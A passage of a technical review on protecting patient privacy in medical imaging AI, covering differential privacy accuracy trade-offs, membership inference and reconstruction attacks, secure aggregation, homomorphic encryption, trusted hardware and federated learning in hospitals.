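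*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how developers can translate a privacy budget, ε, into error rates and attack success so they can justify their choice. For example, a hospital might decide that nobody who starts with a 1% suspicion that a patient was in the training set should be able to raise it above 5%. This limit allows the odds to rise by a factor of at most 5.2, so ε must be at most about 1.65 per patient, with a very small δ. People can then see what the hospital has promised, even if they disagree with the 5% limit.

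## Controlled tests of what differential privacy costs and which attacks it stops

The noise added in private training usually makes a model less accurate. The size of the loss can't be calculated from the theorem, so researchers measure it by training the same model with and without differential privacy. Models that detect common findings in chest X-rays now lose only a few points at an ε below 10 if they were pretrained on other chest X-rays. Models trained from scratch on small collections can lose far more. Some researchers therefore recommend very large values of ε, which barely affect accuracy, while others say that such values guarantee nothing.

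### Accuracy on three medical datasets

Ziller and colleagues chose three datasets of different difficulty. RadImageNet is a large collection of radiology scans, which the model had to sort into categories. The second dataset has 10,015 skin images, from which the model had to identify patients who needed immediate treatment. The third consists of CT scans in which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours. The team trained every model from scratch because it considered pretraining on everyday photographs poorly suited to medical tasks and pretraining on non-public patient scans unacceptable.

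They scored the first two models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. This is stricter than accuracy when one answer is much more common. Only 1,954 of the skin images showed a growth that needed immediate treatment, so a model that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 80% but a Matthews coefficient of 0%. For the outlines, they used the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline.

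| ε | RadImageNet (correlation) | Skin images (correlation) | Liver (Dice) | Liver tumour (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.95% | 15.60% | 42.84% | 0.96% |
| 8 | 68.75% | 37.48% | 74.71% | 3.01% |
| 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | 69.99% | 42.83% | 79.06% | 5.55% |
| 1 billion (RadImageNet: 1 trillion) | 70.83% | 51.98% | 91.20% | 29.73% |
| No differential privacy | 71.83% | 51.66% | 91.58% | 28.38% |

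At ε = 1, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of its score, the skin model did little better than guessing, and the liver tumour model failed completely. The liver tumour model was poor even without privacy, so this test gives little indication of how much performance a good one would lose. At ε = 1 billion, the skin and liver tumour models did about as well as ordinary ones, and the small differences could be due to chance. The RadImageNet model was still slightly worse at ε = 1 trillion.

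### Three attackers and a budget of a billion

Ziller and colleagues assessed the risk of reconstruction under three threat models. All three attackers know the model's design, weights and training settings.

| Threat model | Access to scans | How the team assessed the risk | Risk at ε of a billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Has the dataset, including the target scan, and only has to match a gradient to it | Mathematical limit | Up to 100% |
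| Relaxed | Does not have the target scan, but has a reconstruction method that works perfectly or not at all | Mathematical limit | Up to 100% |
| Realistic | Has no scans | A real attack | 0% |

The "realistic" attacker is a dishonest coordinator in a federation. It adds two layers to the front of the network, makes each hospital train on one image at a time, and recovers the pixels by dividing one part of the gradient by another. This attack recovered every image without differential privacy, but none with it, even at a privacy budget of ε = 10⁹. It began to work only at far larger budgets, recovering 39% of the liver images almost perfectly at ε = 10¹⁵.

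Such a small amount of noise can defeat this attack because the attack recovers each pixel separately, by dividing one gradient entry by another. For the skin images, a privacy budget of a billion meant adding noise of about 2% of the clipping length to every gradient entry. If the clipped gradient has a length of 1 and 500,000 entries of equal size, each entry is about 0.0014. Noise of 0.02 is 14 times as large, so the division gives a meaningless answer.

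An attacker who already has the scan can compute its gradient and compare all 500,000 entries at once. The score is about 1 if the hospital used that scan and about 0 if it did not, with noise of only 0.02, so the attacker will almost never be wrong. The same privacy budget can therefore stop the practical attack and leave the worst-case risk at 100%.

Large batches also protected the images. A coordinator that could alter the network but had to use the real batch size of 3,328 recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images, even without differential privacy. But the team had chosen that batch size for private training. Its best non-private RadImageNet model used batches of 16, which mix far fewer images together.

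### Is a huge budget better than none?

Ziller and colleagues argue that the worst-case attacker is unrealistic, because someone who already has the scans has little reason to attack the model. They call membership inference "of very low practical relevance". They consider it negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, because even a huge privacy budget stopped their reconstruction attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

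They cite earlier theoretical work which found that a budget about as large as the number of values in a record can prevent reconstruction by certain attackers. For a greyscale image 224 pixels wide and high, that budget would be about 50,000. This is a reason to take budgets in the tens of thousands seriously, but not budgets of a billion.

The argument against very large budgets is that they don't mathematically rule out any attack. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider even budgets of 8 to 32 meaningless. The reassuring 0% also comes from one kind of attack, which treats the noisy numbers as exact. A stronger attack could search only among realistic scans, as some attacks on federated updates do. It could probably tolerate more noise, because it would have far fewer possibilities to consider than an attack that treats every pixel as unknown.

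In other experiments, private training gave only partial protection. Mohammadi and colleagues, who reviewed 74 medical studies published up to March 2025, describe two in which it made gradient inversion much less accurate but did not eliminate leakage. In another, some membership attacks still worked when the noise was weak.

Ziller and colleagues warn that their results do not justify arbitrarily high privacy budgets, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit. They recommend a very high budget only if the alternative is no differential privacy at all.

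Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, who co-wrote the paper, have since worked on the 2026 audit by Knolle and colleagues, which treats membership inference as a substantial risk for some patients. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), Kaissis recommends differential privacy as a safeguard and says it doesn't affect the model's calculations. That is too optimistic, because privacy budgets small enough to limit membership inference clearly reduced accuracy in the 2024 experiments. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals had not widely adopted differential privacy, and called on developers to use it or similar measures, or to restrict access to their models.

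*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) gives another reason to care about membership inference: its success rate sets a limit on other attacks. Anyone who can rebuild a patient's X-ray from a model can also tell that the X-ray was in the training set, so if no attacker can infer membership, none can rebuild the X-ray. But a successful membership test doesn't prove that an attacker could rebuild it.

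A huge privacy budget therefore hinders known reconstruction attacks with little loss of accuracy, and a hospital that would otherwise use no protection has little reason to refuse it. Telling patients that such a model is "differentially private" without giving ε would be misleading. A huge budget also gives almost no protection against membership inference, which is the most important risk for the sarcoidosis model because membership in its training data alone reveals the diagnosis.

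### Accuracy by age and sex

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some patients than for others. The study used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients in Aachen, which radiologists had labelled for eight findings, and 1,625 abdominal CT scans from Munich, 867 of which showed pancreatic cancer. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

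| ε | All X-rays | Men | Women | Under 30 | 80 and over | Pancreatic CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.956 |
| 7.89 (CT: 8) | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.993 |
| No differential privacy | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.997 |

The team concluded that private training largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex. It mainly compared each group's share of correct answers with everyone else's. For X-ray patients aged 80 and over, this share was 2.7 percentage points lower than for other patients when the model was trained without privacy, and 1.6 points lower at ε = 0.29. The share was slightly higher for women than for men at all but one privacy budget, although women supplied only about a third of the X-rays.

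Measured by AUC, however, the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 0.035 without privacy to 0.052 at ε = 0.29. Patients under 30 had the best results despite being the smallest group, so group size alone does not explain the gap. Their X-rays are probably easier to read because younger patients have fewer other conditions and cooperate more easily during the scan. Similarly, the findings that were hardest to detect without privacy tended to lose the most when it was added, while the number of examples of a finding barely correlated with the loss.

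Strict privacy affected patients more unevenly in the smaller CT dataset. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 percentage points lower than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without privacy. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set had only 79 patients in that quarter.

The two guarantees also differ in strength. The X-ray guarantee covers a single image, and the patients had more than four on average. The CT guarantee covers a whole patient, but its δ is 0.001, compared with 0.000006 for the X-rays. The CT training set had 975 patients, so its δ is about one over the number of patients, the highest value that Mohammadi and colleagues' review recommends.

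### How clipping can hurt a small group

In ordinary training, a scan that the model gets badly wrong produces a large gradient and so strongly influences the next step. Clipping limits this influence. Suppose nine common cases in a batch pull a weight in one direction and one rare case pulls it in the other. The model already does well on the common cases, so each has a gradient of 0.5, while the rare case has a gradient of −6.

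| | Nine common cases | Rare case | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.5 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Clipping at 1 | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

Clipping makes the weight move in the opposite direction from the one that would help the rare patient, so the model gets worse at the rare case. Because clipping limits the size of that patient's gradient, the gradient can't keep growing as the error does.

Noise makes this worse. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is typically about as large as one patient's maximum contribution, so it can hide the influence of a group with one patient in the batch but not that of a group with a hundred.

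Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which private training widened the gaps between groups on standard computer-vision datasets. They think their own X-ray results were better because the dataset was large, well labelled or both. There is little medical evidence to settle the question. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies of fairness under differential privacy, three of them led by Tayebi Arasteh. In one of those three, which used recordings of speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups more than others.

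### Starting from a network trained on other X-rays

The team pretrained the Aachen model without differential privacy on 210,652 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Pretraining made little difference to ordinary training but helped private training considerably, especially for under-represented groups. A network that already recognises lungs and hearts has less to learn from the noisy gradients of private training. The preprint of the study, *Private, fair and accurate* (2024), reports that private training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

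*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points for training on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The task was to detect four abnormalities and to classify whether each X-ray was clear. The table shows the average AUC across the datasets. The "worst group" is the sex or age group with the lowest AUC in each dataset.

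| Starting point | Without privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Worst group at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| 1.7 billion web images, without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

Without differential privacy, the four pretrained networks scored within 0.03 of one another. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on chest X-rays in the ordinary way scored 0.15 higher than the one pretrained on labelled photographs. It also had the best result for the worst-served group in every dataset. The gap between groups can be misleading on its own. The model that started from random weights had the smallest gap between age groups because its predictions were close to random for everyone.

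Ordinary pretraining gives no privacy guarantee to the patients whose X-rays it uses. The researchers pretrained the network in the last row of the table with differential privacy, at ε = 7.93, on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR images. This lowered AUC by about 0.05 at every privacy budget used in later training, but at ε ≤ 1 the network still beat those pretrained on photographs or web images in every dataset. A hospital could therefore publish such a network for others to build on, with a stated privacy guarantee for the images used to pretrain it.

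LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so it needs less noise in total. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, it raised the AUC at ε ≤ 1 from 0.905 to 0.925, compared with 0.943 without differential privacy.

These results probably overstate how much pretraining would help with a new task, such as predicting whether sarcoidosis will worsen. The networks pretrained on X-rays had already learned to answer the same five questions, including whether there is fluid around the lungs, so they had little left to learn from private training. In 7 of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after a single pass through the data, and all seven had started from these networks.

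The advantage also disappeared when the researchers trained on the other four datasets and tested on the Aachen X-rays, most of which came from intensive care. At ε ≤ 1, pretraining on photographs did slightly better (0.674) than ordinary pretraining on X-rays (0.662).

### More noise for scans that leak more

Standard differentially private training adds the same amount of noise whether a scan is easy or hard to reconstruct. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that varies the noise by image. Before training, each hospital runs a gradient inversion attack on its own images and measures how closely each reconstruction resembles the original. It then gives the images that leak most a smaller share of the privacy budget, and therefore more noise.

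The team used chest X-rays of healthy people and COVID-19 patients to simulate ten hospitals. At ε = 1, the method was 59% accurate, compared with 42% and 45% for two existing private methods, and its images were slightly harder to reconstruct. At ε = 3, it was about 68% accurate, compared with 53% and 61% for the others.

An accuracy of 59% is still far too low for diagnosis. This may be partly because the team trained on one image at a time to give the attacker the best chance. Private training works poorly in that setting because there are no other images to dilute the noise.

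The privacy proof also has a gap. A hospital compares each image with all its others to set that image's share of the budget, so adding Mrs Keller's X-ray would change the noise on everyone else's. The proof treats the shares as fixed and does not account for what they might reveal.

### Which tasks work at a single-digit budget

Mohammadi and colleagues' review shows how much the performance loss from differential privacy varies between types of image. The table gives plain accuracy for some of the studies they cover.

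| Task | Without privacy | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting contrast agent in CT | 99.5% | 97.4% at ε = 8 |
| Diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays | 92.9% | 84.7% at ε = 1, 91.5% at ε = 10 |
| Classifying brain MRI | 88% | 78% at ε = 5.6 |
| Classifying skin images | 69.1% | 43% at ε = 3, 61.2% at ε = 10 |
| Detecting lung cancer in tissue slides | 82% | 81% at ε = 2.9, 78% at ε = 10 |

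The lung cancer model did better with stronger privacy, although the added noise should have made it worse, so small differences in such studies may mean little. Many of the studies also leave out δ, the clipping length or the method of adding up the privacy budget, which makes their values of ε hard to compare. The review describes budgets of 5 to 10 as strong, but the standard formula barely limits membership inference in that range.

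The evidence for useful accuracy at a single-digit ε is strongest for common findings in chest X-rays. With about 150,000 training images, the Aachen model at ε = 7.89 came within 0.023 of its AUC without differential privacy. With suitable pretraining, 12,000 images were enough even at ε ≤ 1. Sorting scans in a very large collection such as RadImageNet also works. The pancreatic cancer result suggests that fewer than 1,000 CT scans can be enough for a single yes-or-no question, but the scans came from one hospital, the numbers of patients with and without cancer were almost equal, and δ was fairly high.

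Around 10,000 skin images were not enough to train a model from scratch, and the models in these tests could not outline small tumours. The sarcoidosis model would also be difficult to train because it has 10,000 X-rays, no existing network has been trained for its task, and it must protect patients rather than single images. Pretraining on other chest X-rays would probably help, but the published results for common findings are a poor guide to how accurate the model would be.

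## Computing on data that no other party can read: proofs and measured costs

Secure aggregation, secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments restrict what the parties running the training, and later the diagnosis, can see while they compute. Differential privacy instead limits what can be learned from the finished model. Hospitals can now sum encrypted model updates with little overhead and get encrypted predictions from small inputs, but training a whole imaging network under encryption is still impractical.

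### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9, and want the coordinator to learn only the total.

1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number: 4 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 3 for B and C.
2. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. The coordinator adds up what it receives.

The numbers wrap round at 100, as hours do at 12, so −4 becomes 96.

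| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +4, +10 | 19 |
| B | 7 | −4, +3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | −10, −3 | 96 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 121, which wraps round to 21 |

A real update has millions of entries, so each pair of hospitals agrees on one short key and expands it into a long list of masks. Cryptographers have proved that the coordinator learns nothing beyond the sum, provided the key exchange is secure, the masks look random, and the hospitals colluding with the coordinator are too few to unmask the others.

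If hospital C disconnects before sending anything, the coordinator has 19 + 6 = 25, which still includes 13 from the masks shared with C. The other hospitals can reveal those masks, and the coordinator can then subtract 13 to get 12, the correct sum for A and B. But if C was only slow and its 96 arrives after the others have revealed the masks, the coordinator can add 13 and read C's update, 9.

The standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, prevents this by having each hospital add an extra mask that it chooses alone. The hospitals give one another pieces of the information needed to remove each mask. For any one hospital, the others help remove either its shared masks or its own mask, but never both.

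No protocol can stop two of three hospitals from working out the third's update, and once C has dropped out, A alone can work out B's. A federation can set a minimum number of participants for each round, but with only three hospitals it has few minimums to choose from.

Raggio and colleagues used a version of this protocol in their MRI study, and it did not affect the quality of the artificial CT scans. Their membership test was less successful with the protocol, but this shows only that it became harder to link a scan to a particular centre. The sum may still reveal whether any of the four centres used the scan.

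### Adding and multiplying random shares

Secure multi-party computation can keep a whole diagnosis private, as well as a sum. Suppose two organisations, each running a computer, must together add the pixel values 137 and 50 without seeing either. A hospital splits each value into two random shares that add up to it, with totals wrapping round to 0 at 1,000.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Both shares combined |
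|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 612 | 525 | 137 |
| Second pixel | 871 | 179 | 50 |
| Sum | 483 | 704 | 187 |

Each computer adds only the numbers in its own column. The first computer can't recover 137 from 612, however powerful it is, because any pixel value could have produced that share. This guarantee doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but it fails completely if the two organisations pool their shares.

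Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work, because the computers have to exchange messages. In a common method, a helper first gives them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. To multiply x = 3 by y = 5 with a = 10 and b = 4, the computers reveal only x − a = −7 and y − b = 1. These reveal nothing about x and y to anyone who doesn't know a and b. The computers then use the formula

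xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

which gives 40 − 28 + 10 − 7 = 15. They can calculate every term on shares. An imaging network needs a huge number of multiplications, and it also has to check which values are negative, which takes still more messages. The connection between the computers therefore often limits the speed. The basic method also assumes that both computers follow the instructions. Versions that detect cheating cost more.

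### PriMIA's test on children's chest X-rays

The best-known attempt to combine these protections in medical imaging is PriMIA, free software that Georgios Kaissis and colleagues published in 2021. They used federated learning, differential privacy and secure aggregation to train a network on 5,163 children's chest X-rays divided among three sites. The network classified each X-ray as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia.

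The resulting model performed about as well as networks trained without these protections, and Kaissis and colleagues described it as expert-level. Their gradient inversion attack could not recover usable images from the protected training. This is good evidence that the protections resisted the attacks of the time, but much stronger attacks have appeared since. The privacy budget was about ε = 6. Under the standard formula, that still allows a membership test to identify up to 40% of members while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 non-members.

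PriMIA also protected the model while it was being used. It split both the new X-ray and the model's weights into shares, so the hospital couldn't copy the model and the model's owner couldn't see the X-ray. It used a form of secret sharing that reduces the number of messages needed to check which values are negative, which matters most when the computers are far apart and each exchange is slow.

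### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, one server can do the calculation alone. A toy version uses a secret key of 7. To encrypt the number 2, the hospital multiplies it by 100, picks a random number, 13, and adds a little noise, 3:

13 × 7 + 200 + 3 = 294

The hospital sends the server the pair (13, 294). Anyone with the key, 7, can subtract 13 × 7 to get 203, round it to 200 and recover the 2. Encrypting the number 3 with a random number of 5 and noise of 4 gives (5, 339). The server adds the pairs to get (18, 633) without knowing what they contain. The hospital computes 633 − 18 × 7 = 507 and rounds it to 500 to get 5, the correct sum.

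The noise in the two numbers, 3 and 4, has added up to 7. If it passed 50, rounding would give the wrong answer. Multiplying encrypted numbers makes the noise grow much faster, so an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. *privateST*, discussed below, allowed for ten. After the limit, a slow operation called bootstrapping can reduce the noise so that more multiplications are possible.

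The toy key is easy to guess, but real schemes use a secret list of thousands of numbers, which an attacker has to recover from many noisy equations. Cryptographers call this problem "learning with errors" (LWE). They can prove that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving a version of LWE, but they assume without proof that LWE is hard.

Much of the recent imaging work uses the CKKS scheme, which handles decimals and treats the noise like a rounding error. CKKS packs a list of thousands of values into each ciphertext. It can add, multiply and rotate these lists. Rotation moves values to new positions so that the server can combine neighbouring pixels. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports that rotations take more than half of the prediction time and that memory is a major bottleneck.

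CKKS can't directly check whether a number is negative. Many networks need this check because their activation function, max(0, x), replaces negative values with zero. Developers therefore replace this function with a polynomial that behaves similarly, such as 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25x².

| x | max(0, x) | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 30.25 |

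The approximation is reasonable between −1 and 1 but poor outside that range, so developers have to keep the network's values small and often retrain the network with the polynomial in place. A longer polynomial fits better but uses more of the permitted multiplications.

### Measured costs in imaging

Encryption adds the least overhead when hospitals use it only to add up their updates. *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis*, a 2024 study, used it this way for one radiology task and one tissue-slide task. Training ran at normal speed inside each hospital. In the simplest version, all the hospitals share one decryption key, so a coordinator that gets the key from any of them can read everyone's updates.

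Diagnosis on encrypted data takes more computing resources, and the amount depends heavily on what the hospital sends. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), the hospital's computer turned each tissue image into a list of 768 numbers, and the server classified the encrypted list. *privateST* encrypted the tissue images themselves and predicted which genes were active in each part of the tissue.

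| Encrypted step | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Adding updates, radiology | Under 1% of computing time | Not given |
| Adding updates, tissue slides | Under 5% of computing time | Not given |
| Classifying a 768-number list | 66 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.8 unencrypted | 326 KB per image |
| Predicting gene activity from a 64-pixel image | Not given | 48 KB grows to 11 MB |
| The same from a 224-pixel image (estimate) | Not given | 588 KB grows to over 134 MB |

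The 768-number method reached an accuracy of 90.02%, a modest drop from the unencrypted version, and needed 411 MB of memory and no graphics processor. Encrypting the list is worthwhile because such lists can identify patients, as Bajar and colleagues found with brain scans. However, the hospital must run the largest part of the network itself, so the method is of little use to a clinic without suitable computers or a company that wants to keep its whole model secret. *PRICE* (2026) similarly divides the work between a local device and the cloud.

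*privateST* shows why so many systems avoid encrypting full images. Its 529 image patches take up almost 6 GB when encrypted at 64 pixels, and would take up about 71 GB at 224 pixels. *privateST* shrinks the images to make the method practical, but shrinking a chest X-ray that much could remove small details needed for diagnosis.

These results put the current practical limit for encrypted computation between a short list of numbers and a full-size scan. A hospital can get an encrypted prediction from a short list of numbers in a fraction of a second. Running a deep network on an encrypted full-size scan is possible in principle, but the storage and network traffic are hard to justify for routine work. Training is harder still because it repeats the calculation many times for every image.

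### Protected processors and the attacks of 2025

A trusted execution environment avoids most of this overhead because the processor computes on unencrypted data. The processor encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, so the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The hospital checks which program is running before it sends any scans.

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
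2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected.
4. If both are correct, the hospital sends the scans, encrypted so that only this program can open them.

No mathematical proof covers the hardware, so the hospital has to assume that nobody can read the protected memory or extract the chip's signing key. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke this assumption on server chips. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than $50, and the equipment for the others cost around $1,000.

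The attacks exploit memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, so an attacker can recognise repeated values or put old ones back. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered signing keys, which an operator could use to send the hospital a valid-looking report from an unprotected machine.

Intel and AMD say that their trusted execution environments don't cover physical attacks. The environments remain useful against remote intruders, who can't install a device on a memory slot. But a cloud company's staff can open the server, and hospitals often want this technology so that they don't have to trust those staff. A hospital gets better protection if it also controls who can enter the machine room.

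### When the result itself reveals a patient

All four methods hide the calculation, but someone has to receive the result, and the result can reveal private data. Suppose two hospitals use secure computation to count their sarcoidosis patients. The count is 412 on Monday and 413 on Tuesday, and Mrs Keller is the only new patient at either hospital between the two counts. Anyone who sees both counts and knows she was the only new patient can infer her diagnosis, even though the protocol worked correctly.

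A trained model can reveal membership in the same way unless the hospitals also use differential privacy.

Encryption can make some attacks harder to stop. A company that offers encrypted diagnosis can't see the images its customers send, so it can't reject altered photographs like those Shen and colleagues used to copy a model. It also can't notice when a customer sends slightly different versions of one patient's X-ray to test whether the model was trained on it.

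### Hidden updates and poisoned ones

Secure aggregation also makes it harder to catch a dishonest hospital. Suppose hospital C sends 900 instead of 9. A coordinator that can see the updates 5, 7 and 900 can take the median, 7, and ignore the bad value. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the total, 912. It may suspect something is wrong but can't tell which hospital caused it.

A careful attacker would send a less obvious number. Raggio and colleagues cite work showing that one compromised participant can plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model in a single round by scaling up its update to outweigh the others. If three hospitals take a simple average of one model parameter, and the two honest ones send 0.4 and 0.6, an attacker who wants the average to be 0.9 can send 1.7. The attacker has to estimate the other two values, which is easier late in training, when they change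 little from round to round.

In the MRI study, a poisoned model could produce slightly wrong CT densities, which would affect the patient's calculated radiation dose. Raggio and colleagues warn that standard image-quality measures may not detect such errors.

Hospitals can reduce the conflict without giving up secrecy by testing each new shared model on their own patients before accepting it. They can also require a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is below a maximum size, which would block the 900 but not a small, carefully chosen change. Or they can calculate the median with secure multi-party computation or inside a trusted execution environment, so that nobody sees the separate updates. This takes more computation than a sum, and the median can discard the honest update of a hospital with unusual patients.

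### The lattice results and scans that must stay secret for decades

The noisy equations behind homomorphic encryption, known as learning with errors (LWE), can be turned into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In plain LWE, each key needs a large table of random numbers. Ring-LWE generates the table from a single row by an algebraic rule, which saves much space and lets one ciphertext carry thousands of values. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured. CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, as *PRICE* notes, and so do most practical homomorphic schemes.

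On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by AI, that uses this structure and needs a large quantum computer. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the attack doesn't threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Anthropic found no improved attack for ordinary computers, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Three days later, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

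Neither assessment establishes how the attack affects homomorphic encryption. NIST's statement covers only its own standards, which don't include a homomorphic scheme, and CIRG's estimate of the computing resources needed for the attack covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to CIRG, the attack's advantage increases with the ring degree n, which is the length of the row that generates the table. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. Homomorphic schemes usually use few components and a large n, which is 65,536 in *privateST*.

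Doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 would square the work an attack requires if that work grew like 2ⁿ, but would multiply it by only about two billion if it grew like n^(log₂ n). The new attack has this slower kind of growth when the number of components is fixed. These figures leave out constants, which are enormous here, so they don't show that anyone could carry out the attack.

Homomorphic encryption therefore appears more exposed in theory than NIST's standards, but how much more is unclear. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, initially argued that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later update that the computation required also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, a measure of how many structured components it has. The effect on real encryption may depend on whether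 someone can reduce this growth. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the amount of noise and the number at which values wrap round also make a large difference. Homomorphic schemes use different values for both than ML-KEM does, so they need their own estimates.

Attacks using ordinary computers have also advanced in theory. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to derive an attack on Ring-LWE for secret keys that contain only zeros and ones. The derivation relies on a theorem from other recent preprints, and Smart does not claim that the attack is practical.

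*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. Her argument is convincing for a scan that a server processes and deletes the same day, but less so for a child's X-ray, which may need to stay private for 70 years. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future.

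Someone who keeps an encrypted scan can wait for better ways to decrypt it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A hospital can switch to a stronger scheme for new scans, but it can't re-encrypt a copy that somebody else has kept.

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. This works well for sending a file but not for homomorphic calculation, because the server has to remove the outer layer before it can compute on the inner one. Moving to unstructured lattices would avoid the new attack but lose the efficiency that makes encrypted imaging barely practical now. A hospital can still choose settings with a wide safety margin, send a short list of features instead of the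 scan, and require the server to delete the ciphertext. For the most sensitive images, it can use secret shares held by separate organisations, since a single share reveals nothing, regardless of future advances in mathematics. The connections that carry the shares still need strong encryption.

Those connections may be the more urgent problem. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice results. Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used for key exchange and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

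If he is right, some federations' secure aggregation is at risk too, because hospitals often use elliptic curves to agree on their masks. A coordinator that kept the key-exchange messages and the masked updates could later recompute the masks and read each hospital's update. Intel's signed reports on its protected environments also use a 256-bit curve, so an attacker might be able to forge them without accessing the server. Hospitals can replace the key exchange with ML-KEM and leave the rest of the aggregation protocol largely unchanged, but the new keys won't protect updates that someone has already recorded.

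## What hospital federations have done in practice

Most published studies of federated learning in medicine simulated separate hospitals on the researchers' own computers, using public data. A few projects have trained imaging models across real hospitals, including one with 71, and the shared models usually did better than models trained at a single hospital. The best-known projects relied mainly on ordinary network security and trust between the hospitals, and their papers do not describe doctors using the models in routine care.

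### Real hospitals and pretend ones

Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, argue that the term "federated learning" is used for very different kinds of study. They propose a scale modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, and want authors to state their study's level in the abstract.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | One hospital trains alone |
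| 1 | Researchers split one dataset into pretend hospitals |
| 2 | Researchers bring several hospitals' data together, then split them again |
| 3 | Each hospital keeps its own data, and people set up and start the training |
| 4 | As level 3, with standard data formats and automatic combination of updates |
| 5 | Training runs continuously inside live hospital systems without human help |

Levels 1 and 2 are useful for testing algorithms, but they don't require hospitals to agree on rules for joint training, install software behind their firewalls or prepare their data without outside help.

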